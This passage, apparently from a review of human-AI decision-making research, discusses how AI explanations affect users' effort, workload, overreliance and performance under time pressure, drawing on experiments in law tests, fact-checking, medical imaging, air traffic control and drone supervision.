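Fok and Weld had predicted a difference like this with an imaginary maze in which the user must find the nearest of three exits. Seeing the route to one exit does not help, because the user still has to measure the other two, but seeing all three routes makes the comparison easy. Similarly, a reader who sees what is right or wrong with each of the four LSAT options can compare them and may notice that the AI has chosen badly.

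This interpretation is plausible but untested. The two kinds of explanation also differed in author, wording and length. The students attended university in Israel, so short descriptions of the options may have helped just by making difficult English text easier to read. Cohen and colleagues did not report how long people took, so it is unclear whether the explanations saved effort.

The improvement in error recovery is also less certain than the improvement in accuracy. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the 20-point increase has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and more if individuals differ a lot. The paper reports the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

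The results were different in the team's second experiment, which used visual puzzles. People who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error recovery of the four groups with AI (16.2%), and those who saw probabilities had the highest (37.5%), although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate sentences about shapes back into the picture. Similarly, the written directions in the mazes contained the information but took effort to use. However, the puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different AI models, so the form of the task is only one possible cause of the difference.

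### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

An AI can also show the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and asking for more research. Half the verdicts were wrong.

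One group saw only this information. A second also saw an explanation of how the documents supported the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain.

| Explanation | Participants who opened every document | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

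Participants who saw explanations opened fewer documents than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the verdicts. The explanations quoted relevant passages and identified the documents, so they may have saved participants some reading with little harm. But the margin of error for acceptance of wrong verdicts is about eight points either way, so the reasons given for the verdicts could still have done noticeable harm.

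All but three participants opened at least one document, whereas most people in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a link. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more because the evidence was on the same page, which fits the effort account. They also mention that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering trivia questions.

Everyone in this study had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance. Choosing more research is also easier than working out the right verdict. Participants who relied more on the evidence trusted the AI less, but those who distrusted it from the start may have read more carefully.

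Someone who opens a document may still miss a mistake. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, but overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot again. This takes very little effort, but d may be close to zero because the chatbot can repeat its mistake.

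### What effort does not explain

Explanations can raise confidence without helping people find mistakes, as they did in the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also made people more confident. Effort alone doesn't explain this, because longer explanations take more effort to read.

Tone also affects whether users agree with an answer, though it doesn't change how long it takes to look something up or the consequences of a mistake. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong.

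All of these cases fit the rule as a fall in q, the perceived chance of a mistake, but the rule does not explain why length or warmth should lower q. Explaining that requires psychology, such as the tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding.

People also seem unaware of making any such calculation. In an optional survey, 91 of the participants in the biography experiment rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong answers. Their ratings did not differ significantly between easy and hard decisions, or with and without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people weigh effort against benefits subconsciously, so this result does not refute their account. But it means that researchers cannot test the account just by asking people.

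The rule also has four quantities to adjust, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. Zhang and colleagues expected explanations not to affect easy decisions, because people could make those without help. When explanations did reduce overreliance on easy decisions, they proposed that people could verify the AI because they already knew the answer. That may be right, but if explanations had helped only with hard decisions, the effort saved would have explained that result just as easily. A stricter test would measure how likely people think a mistake is, how long a check takes and how often it succeeds, then use those figures to predict who will check.

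## How explanations add mental work

An explanation can make an answer quicker to check, but the user has to read it first. Suppose a loan officer opens an application and sees "high risk" above a chart of twelve coloured bars. The officer has to work out what the bars mean, find the ones that matter and compare them with the applicant's file. If this takes more effort than it saves, the explanation has added to the officer's workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what a person can supply at that moment.

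### Working memory and three kinds of load

People do this work in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while they think about it. Most adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, so someone who reads twelve bars in a row will probably lose track of the first few. Grouping related items leaves fewer to remember. An experienced officer may see missed payments, an overdrawn account and a recent payday loan as one item, "short of cash", while a trainee has to remember all three.

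Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, divides the demands on working memory into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. A loan application with two incomes, a guarantor and a disputed debt is hard to judge however well the software presents it. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as a chart that uses red for higher risk on one screen and for a higher credit score on the next. Germane load is the effort of learning, for example when a loan officer notices that the system keeps marking down self-employed applicants.

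So a lower workload is not always an improvement. It can fall because a clearer chart spares the officer wasted effort, or because the officer stops thinking about how the system behaves and so learns less about where it makes mistakes.

People also don't necessarily prefer the shortest explanation. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people rank six written explanations of an AI decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Overall, participants ranked the explanation that listed every cause first for sufficiency, clarity, usefulness and trust. For a refused loan, however, they preferred short explanations of what would have got them the loan, or of how they differed from a successful applicant. But the participants only read about these decisions and had no mistakes to catch, so their rankings may not show which explanations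 they could use at work.

### What reading an explanation involves

The loan officer first has to read the system's answer, say a 30% chance of default. The officer then has to work out whether "+14" in the explanation means percentage points, and whether it compares this applicant with the average one or with a perfect one. Next, the officer compares the explanation with the case by looking up the missed payments in the file. Finally, if the system's answer conflicts with the officer's own, the officer has to decide which is wrong. Each later step requires remembering something from the earlier ones.

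Even professionals can find explanations hard to decode. In workshops described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians said that LIME charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, particularly when they had to work out how several features together had led to a diagnosis. They also said that explanations of individual cases helped them trust an AI system's decisions, especially when the explanations matched their clinical knowledge.

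Disagreeing with an AI system also takes time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. People took about twice as long over the final decision when the suggestion disagreed with their own answer as when it agreed.

### How researchers measure workload

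The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also see every possible pair of these six items and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the choices serve as weights:

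workload = sum of (rating × number of times chosen) ÷ 15

Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, or ask only one or two of the questions. An average can hide opposite changes. If an explanation raises mental demand from 40 to 60 and lowers frustration from 50 to 30, the average stays the same. People can also rate a task as easy because they missed what was hard about it, as when an officer doesn't notice that the explanation contradicts the file.

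Response time doesn't depend on people's opinions, but it is ambiguous. People may decide quickly because they understood the explanation at a glance or because they ignored it, and they may decide slowly because they were confused or were checking carefully.

Researchers can measure spare capacity by adding a second task. While judging applications, the officer might also have to press a key whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed responses suggest that judging the applications leaves little attention to spare. But the second task adds work of its own, and some people will neglect the applications to keep up with the tones, so researchers have to measure performance on both tasks.

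Brain recordings can track effort without interrupting anyone. Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When people work harder, theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) tend to grow stronger at the front of the head, and alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12) tend to weaken further back. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, combined the two:

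workload index = theta strength at the front ÷ alpha strength further back

Fatigue, stress and electrical noise can distort this index. It also can't separate the effort of learning from the effort of deciphering a bad chart, and a low value could mean someone has stopped thinking about the problem.

### Medical students and chest X-rays

Some explanations appear to reduce workload considerably. For *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 medical students and analysed the responses of 246. Each student judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five kinds of explanation. After each X-ray, they rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

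| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 s |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55% | 51.7 s |
| What change would reverse the answer | 5 | 65% | 49.8 s |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60.1 s |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 s |
| Which area of the X-ray mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 s |

All five kinds of explanation significantly reduced effort compared with no explanation. Students found the explanation of the whole model among the most demanding, and it helped them least, perhaps because it contained little information about the X-ray in front of them. They spent longer on the similar X-rays than on the explanation of what would reverse the answer, but found the X-rays less demanding.

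The comparison with no explanation is hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether students saw the AI model's answers in that condition. With two possible answers, their 49% accuracy was no better than guessing. They could have done far better by copying the model, which was right on 96% of the images used to validate it. If they didn't see its answers, much of the apparent benefit of explanations could have come from learning or guessing those answers.

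The differences between the five kinds are more informative, but each kind came with its own pair of X-rays, and each student saw only one of the two. Although a physician had checked that the cases were equally difficult, small differences between the images could still have affected the results.

Herm also combined effort, performance and time into a score for mental efficiency. The idea comes from research on teaching, where the original formula leaves out time:

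mental efficiency = (performance − effort) ÷ √2

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average. In Herm's version, highlighting the relevant area scored highest (0.34) and no explanation scored lowest (−0.34). But someone who copies the AI's answer without thinking also scores high if the AI is usually right. Herm suspects that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance and recommends testing whether students can still recognise the model's mistakes.

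### Clinicians and air traffic controllers

Experiments with professionals have found smaller or less consistent changes in workload. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images unaided, ten with an AI system's diagnosis, and then three more sets of ten with increasingly detailed information. After each set, they answered the NASA-TLX questions about mental demand and stress on a five-point scale. The table compares their ratings with those for the diagnosis alone.

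| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and the tumour's location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities and location, with areas of high and low confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the 0.39-point rise in stress was statistically significant (p = 0.015). With six comparisons, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, so the rise could be due to chance. The rise was also smaller when the clinicians saw even more detail, which would be unexpected if extra information caused the stress.

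All the clinicians went through the sets in the same order, so practice could have made the later sets easier and hidden an increase in mental demand, while tiredness could have added to the stress. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the detail in the last set increased mental demand. Mental demand was slightly higher in that set than in the one before, but still lower than with the diagnosis alone.

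Cartocci and colleagues tested two displays with 11 experienced air traffic controllers and 10 students near the end of their training, varying the order in which participants used them. An AI system proposed how to redirect aircraft that were on course to come too close together. One display showed only the proposed routes and instructions. The other used heat maps to show the routes that the system had considered, with green for those that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red for those that did not.

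The EEG index was significantly lower with the heat maps (p = 0.034), by a similar amount for experts and students. This is plausible, because without them a controller checking a proposed turn would have to imagine where several aircraft will be a few minutes later. Participants were also more willing to use the system with heat maps, though they did not expect the maps to improve their work more than the plain display would.

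In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain display. They worried that heat maps would clutter the screen, hide critical information and draw too much attention to one part of the screen. Participants considered the maps more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. The EEG result doesn't settle whether the experts were right, because it comes from one simulated scenario per display and Cartocci and colleagues did not record how quickly or accurately participants resolved the conflicts. The maps may have made a single conflict easier to think about but could still be distracting in busy airspace.

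### Effects on working time

Explanations can cancel out the time an AI system saves. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), optometrists decided which patients to refer to a specialist for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation were significantly faster than those who worked without AI. Those who also saw explanations took about as long as those without AI, probably because they had more text and images to go through.

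The extra time did not make the optometrists more accurate. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the 87 optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, and that adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The AI alone was right 80% of the time.

In other work, the extra time has brought better results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They took about twice as long with a transparent AI system as with one that gave only answers, but their results were more accurate. Their counts of awakenings were most accurate when they used the transparent system for quality control rather than from the start. Some participants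 were as fast with the transparent system as the fastest participants were with the other, and several seemed to consult explanations only when they needed them. The extra time might therefore shrink with practice.

Explanations can also save time. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports that six ophthalmologists screened photographs for eye damage from diabetes faster with explanations than with the AI's answers alone or without AI. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, novice ophthalmologists took longer to look for a fungal eye infection with an AI system's answers than without them. Adding explanatory maps removed some of the extra time.

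These results may differ because a mark on an image can shorten a search that the doctor would have to make anyway, whereas a paragraph or a list of scores is extra reading. None of the experiments tested this directly, and the two smallest had only six and eight participants.

The length of a whole appointment also matters more than a few seconds per image. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency in both diagnosis and treatment, along with their accuracy and their views of the system.

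### Seeing how a model works but missing its mistakes

Too much information could also make people overlook something important. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a simple model. Some participants saw only the apartment's features and the model's predicted price. Others also saw how much each feature, such as an extra bathroom, added to that price. The model used either two features or eight.

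Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting what it would do. But seeing a model's workings did not lead people to follow its predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added the usual amount for each bathroom.

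Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. People who see eight amounts and how they add up, as well as the apartment's features, have much more to read than people who see only the features. They may follow the arithmetic without asking whether an apartment with such a strange number of bathrooms makes sense. In a later experiment, an on-screen message pointing out unusual features reduced the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings.

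That fits the overload account, but a warning would also help if people were reassured that the result was right by seeing a calculation in which every step is correct. The researchers inferred overload from people's mistakes. Measuring workload as well, for example with a second task, could help show which account is right.

### Explanations that people do not read

An explanation adds little work for someone who skips it. Spillner and colleagues discovered by accident how common skipping can be when, to test attention, they hid an instruction in some explanations telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. Across the experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the final decision in 44.8% of cases.

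They were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI, and the quickest final decisions were at least as accurate as the slowest. The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People had little reason to read an explanation for an answer they already believed, so the 87% is probably higher than the rate at which they skip explanations in general. Still, users who read explanations only when the AI disagrees with them will miss the mistakes that they and the AI both make.

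The format of the explanation made a large difference to how long people took, even though all three formats in the experiment contained the same kind of information about which facts had influenced the prediction. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long to make the final decision with highlighted data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text.

The slower formats were also more persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations made the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer about 6.5 times as high as with no explanation (margin of error 2 to 22 times). With text, these people switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the extra time they spent apparently did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

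This experiment does not show that unread explanations raise trust, though they might if people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound. In the case with the hidden instruction, everyone already agreed with the AI, so nobody could show trust by switching to its answer. The formats that changed the most minds were also the ones people spent the longest on, which suggests that people read at least part of them.

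To learn whether an explanation affects people who don't read it, researchers would have to compare people who disagreed with the AI and skipped its explanation with similar people who saw only the answer. Malin Eiband's finding that empty explanations earned about as much trust as real ones comes closer to answering this question, but people may have read the empty explanations and found them acceptable.

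### Explanations that people avoid

People can also decline an explanation because they would rather not know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and choose which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. An AI system rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

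Mental effort explains only part of why participants avoided explanations. Those who earned more if the borrower repaid were especially likely to avoid explanations that might reveal the influence of race or gender. In one version of the experiment, they skipped explanations more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment, by about ten percentage points. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender, even though there was still an explanation to read. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, in which these participants wanted the profitable prediction without facing the possibility that it was discriminatory.

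A second experiment points to a difficulty with reasoning. Participants considered a borrower who had not worked for two years and whom the AI had labelled high risk. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants could now conclude that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. If something else had caused the label, they would have more reason to take it seriously. Yet they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

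## What explanations do under time pressure and multitasking

A busy user may not have time to read an explanation. Suppose a fraud analyst receives a suspicious payment every 60 seconds and needs 50 seconds to judge each one using an AI system's answer. Reading the system's explanation takes another 20 seconds. An analyst who reads every explanation spends 70 seconds per payment and is ten minutes behind after an hour. To keep up, the analyst can read at most half of the explanations.

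For the rest, the analyst needs a rule of thumb. Accepting every answer that doesn't look absurd lets the AI's plausible mistakes through, while sticking to a first impression wastes much of the AI's help. Skipping an explanation can still be sensible, such as when the payment is small. The analyst avoids the problem only if an explanation saves about as much time as it takes to read, perhaps by pointing to the one earlier transaction that decides the case.

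People who handle several tasks also have to decide which deserve attention. Alami's dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, which includes an observational case study and two controlled experiments, found that people performed worse and used explained AI less effectively when their workload was high or the task had low priority. So even a good explanation may help little with a task the user considers secondary. Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations.

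### Working against a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how a timer affects people's reliance on AI. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of rules. One rule might be that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another that an alien with low blood pressure, a migraine, thirst and bloating needs tranquillisers. The AI recommended a medicine and gave an intermediate symptom as its reason, such as low blood pressure in this example, which participants could check against the rules.

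Participants earned 1 point for choosing the best medicine for an alien and half a point for a second-best one. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one for a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red when the time ran out, but they could still answer.

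The table shows results without timers, then with them. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| Advice and explanation | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown from the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

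Among people who saw the AI's advice from the start, timers significantly increased overreliance but hardly lowered the average score. Half of the AI's flawed recommendations were still worth half a point, and people in a hurry probably also accepted more of its best recommendations.

The second-best medicines show how a hurried user can check an explanation and still overrely on the AI. The explanation for such a medicine could be correct, so a participant who looked for the intermediate symptom would find it, confirm that the medicine worked and move on. To discover that another medicine was better, the participant had to work through the remaining rules, and the explanation didn't make that any faster.

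Whether giving advice from the start was worth the extra overreliance depends on what happens to the patients left untreated. At the speeds in the table, a person under time pressure could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice from the start, for roughly 22 points. With advice after their own answer, they could treat about 22 aliens, for roughly 17 points. The faster arrangement might be better in a clinic where untreated patients deteriorate, despite the mistakes, but the slower one would probably be better if the remaining patients could safely wait until the next day.

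An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that time pressure can keep affecting people after it is removed. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown from the start was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not significant. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers were gone. Experiments in which the same person works both with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate the deadline's effect.

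Every participant who received advice also saw an explanation, so neither experiment shows whether explanations made the timers' effect better or worse.

### Pressure before and after the advice

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer a question, see an AI system's suggestion and then make a final decision. They varied the time people had to give their first answer and to reconsider it. People with less time to reconsider kept their own answer more often. The effect of a rushed first answer depended on the task.

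*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that seems to have found the opposite. Participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Both results make sense if people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first because they lack the time to find fault with it. Time pressure would then increase overreliance when people start from the AI's answer and underreliance when they start from their own.

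In the alien experiment, the marginal rise in overreliance from 36% to 44% when people answered first does not fit this account neatly. But people there were under time pressure for both their first and final answers, and those who had rushed their first answer may have trusted it less when the AI disagreed.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either unaided or with advice from an automated aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before people had inspected the image, the shorter time harmed performance with or without the aid, but when it came afterwards, only those without the aid did worse.

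Getting advice after the inspection therefore protected people from some of the effects of time pressure. However, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure never improved their performance, although people who defer more to an aid that outperforms them should make fewer mistakes. Rieger and Manzey varied when the advice came and how reliable it was, but not whether it came with reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how explanations would change the result.

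### Emergency treatment of injured children

In an emergency, doctors make decisions while information about the patient is still arriving. Mastrianni and colleagues recreated this situation for 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians, who judged 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. A voice described each child's injuries and examination for about 90 seconds. Participants had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery no later than 30 seconds after the report ended.

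In some cases, they had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the vital signs and injuries as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the rest, the same kind of summary ended with an estimate of risk and a recommendation on each treatment. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a right decision | 95% confidence interval |
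|---|---|---|
| Summary against no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the combined display produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI. The direct comparison between a recommendation and a summary was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that a recommendation is better. Neither display made people slower.

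Many recommendations also came too late to change participants' answers. They appeared at the end of the spoken report, and in 134 of 408 decisions, participants had already answered and moved on to the next case. In about half of all decisions in the experiment, participants chose an initial answer before hearing any findings from the hospital examination. Participants who saw a recommendation switched to match it only 17 times, 15 times when it was right and twice when it was wrong.

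Something else may have contributed to the improvement. Final answers that participants chose before the end of the report were right 64% of the time in cases with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only the summary, although participants had seen the same kind of display up to that point. The 64% figure excludes 16 wrong answers that participants corrected after seeing a recommendation, but that explains only part of the gap. The rest may be due to chance, or participants may have listened differently when they expected advice.

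Earlier recommendations would reach more doctors before they decide, but would be less accurate because the AI would have less information about the patient. An explanation that arrives with the recommendation may also come too late, after the doctor has asked a nurse to prepare blood and turned to something else.

Stress may also affect what clinicians can take in. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed steps but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. Reading an unfamiliar explanation depends on the abilities that suffered. Hou and colleagues also interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, who worried that AI would disrupt their work and their teams' coordination.

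The physicians who helped Mastrianni and colleagues design the displays wanted them short, with abnormal values and recent changes easy to see. Some valued the summary for understanding what a recommendation was based on. But no participant in the experiment saw a recommendation without the summary, so the results do not show whether the summary improved decisions.

### Operators who supervise drones

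An older line of research gives a more favourable picture of explanations in demanding work. It concerns people who supervise automated systems such as drones or industrial plants, and it calls the amount that a system shows them about its plans and reasons "transparency". In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a model with three levels. A system that recommends which vehicle to send to a search area might show the following:

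- **Level 1, its goal and intention:** "Send the boat. Speed matters most on this mission."
- **Level 2, its reasons:** "Heavy rain will slow the truck."
- **Level 3, the expected outcome:** "The boat should arrive in 14 minutes and the truck in 19."

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested such displays with 131 students. For each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and adjust for conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

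For half of the missions, the display showed roughly Level 1 information. For the other half, it also showed which conditions the adviser had taken into account and how they would affect both vehicles. With this extra information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the adviser more.

Many other experiments had similar results. According to the same paper, Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that greater transparency helped people who managed uncrewed vehicles use advice more accurately, without slowing them down or raising their workload. The paper also cites several publications, including a 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, that report better use of automation with no increase in time or perceived workload.

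These results seem to conflict with experiments in which explanations took longer to read or appeared to overload people. The most likely reason is that the extra information here replaced work the operators had to do anyway. A student who sees that rain will add five minutes to the truck's journey no longer has to find the rain on the map and calculate the delay, whereas a loan officer who sees twelve feature scores still has to read the applicant's file.

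Practice and presentation probably help as well. The students saw each display 100 times, so they had time to learn where to look, and professional operators get far more practice. In many experiments on explanations, participants see an unfamiliar chart only a few times. A short message beside the relevant vehicle also takes less effort to use than a paragraph in a separate window. But the experiment with the students did not vary practice, layout or length, so it cannot show how much each matters.

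The two lines of research also conflict less about catching mistakes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier experiments on uncrewed vehicles in which transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mostly by making them accept more of the right advice. It also made them more inclined to agree in general. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people with more transparent automation rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from right advice. Operators can therefore find a display easy to use and still miss the automation's mistakes, as people did when they saw the workings of the apartment-price model.

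The effect of transparency also seems to depend on how reliable people expect the automation to be. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable it was. Greater transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. They may have looked at the extra information less carefully when they did not expect a mistake.

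### Several tasks at once

Choosing a vehicle is demanding, but the students had only one decision to make at a time, whereas pilots have to divide their attention. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel. An automated system could take over some of these tasks when it estimated that the pilot's workload was too high. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds at which the system would take over.

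Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking, and they recommend hiding such information by default. Their figures do not clearly support this. Pilots rated their workload at 61.0 out of 100 on average with the panel and 61.4 without it. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the signs restored, pilots on average scored higher with the panel on multitasking efficiency (0.80 against 0.63) and on responding to warning lights.

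The panel may have drawn the pilots' attention to the system's forecast at the expense of the tasks themselves. On questions about what would happen next, they scored 0.63 out of 1 with the panel and 0.29 without it. On questions about what had been going on, such as which tasks the system had taken over, they scored 0.70 with it and 0.78 without it. But the study is weak evidence that transparency overloads pilots, and its recommendation to hide the panel seems premature.

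### Explanations under different deadlines

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether time pressure changes the effect of explanations by varying both the automation's transparency and the deadline in a vehicle task. People had either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter deadline made them use the automation's advice less accurately and raised their perceived workload. Greater transparency made their use of the advice more accurate overall, but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

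This result narrows what the favourable experiment with 131 students can show, because Tatasciore and Loft treated its 25-second limit as low time pressure. Transparency may still help people who have half as long, but it does not make up for the lost time. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information.

The master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (Greinecker, 2025) tested explanations that look more like those of current image classifiers. In the experiment, 239 people decided whether the cartoon character Waldo was visible in crowded pictures. An AI system suggested an answer, and some participants also saw its confidence, a mock LIME explanation overlaid on the picture, or both. Everyone had a time limit for half of the pictures.

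The time limit made people less accurate and less confident, but more trusting of the AI and more likely to follow it. The visual explanations made them faster and increased their trust in the AI and agreement with it, but did not make them more accurate. Agreement rose mainly when the AI correctly found Waldo and when it wrongly suggested he was absent.

The effort needed to check each kind of answer could explain part of this. Users can confirm at a glance that Waldo is where the AI highlights him, but if it suggests that he is absent, they still have to search the whole picture because no highlight can prove it. A person in a hurry may still accept both answers just as readily. Greinecker warns that a doctor could make the same mistake when an AI system overlooks a tumour.

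Few experiments vary both the explanation and the deadline. Others use a single deadline, which shows how explanations work at that speed but not what time pressure changes. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), for example, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues gave 34 people six seconds for each decision about a distorted photograph. People relied too much on the AI when brain recordings showed a high workload, and heat maps made no significant difference. Because the time limit never varied, the experiment cannot show whether the heat maps were useless or six seconds was too short to use them.

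## Interface changes that reduce one failure and what they cost

If people accept wrong answers because they hardly think about the explanation, a designer can make them stop and think first. The software might hide the AI's answer until the user has entered their own, or show it only after a delay. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Doctors use similar ones, such as checklists and time-outs, to avoid hasty diagnoses. Other designs shorten the explanation, adapt it to the user, or replace the recommendation with evidence.

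### Pauses and forced first judgments

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for the replacements it suggested. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately, while others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

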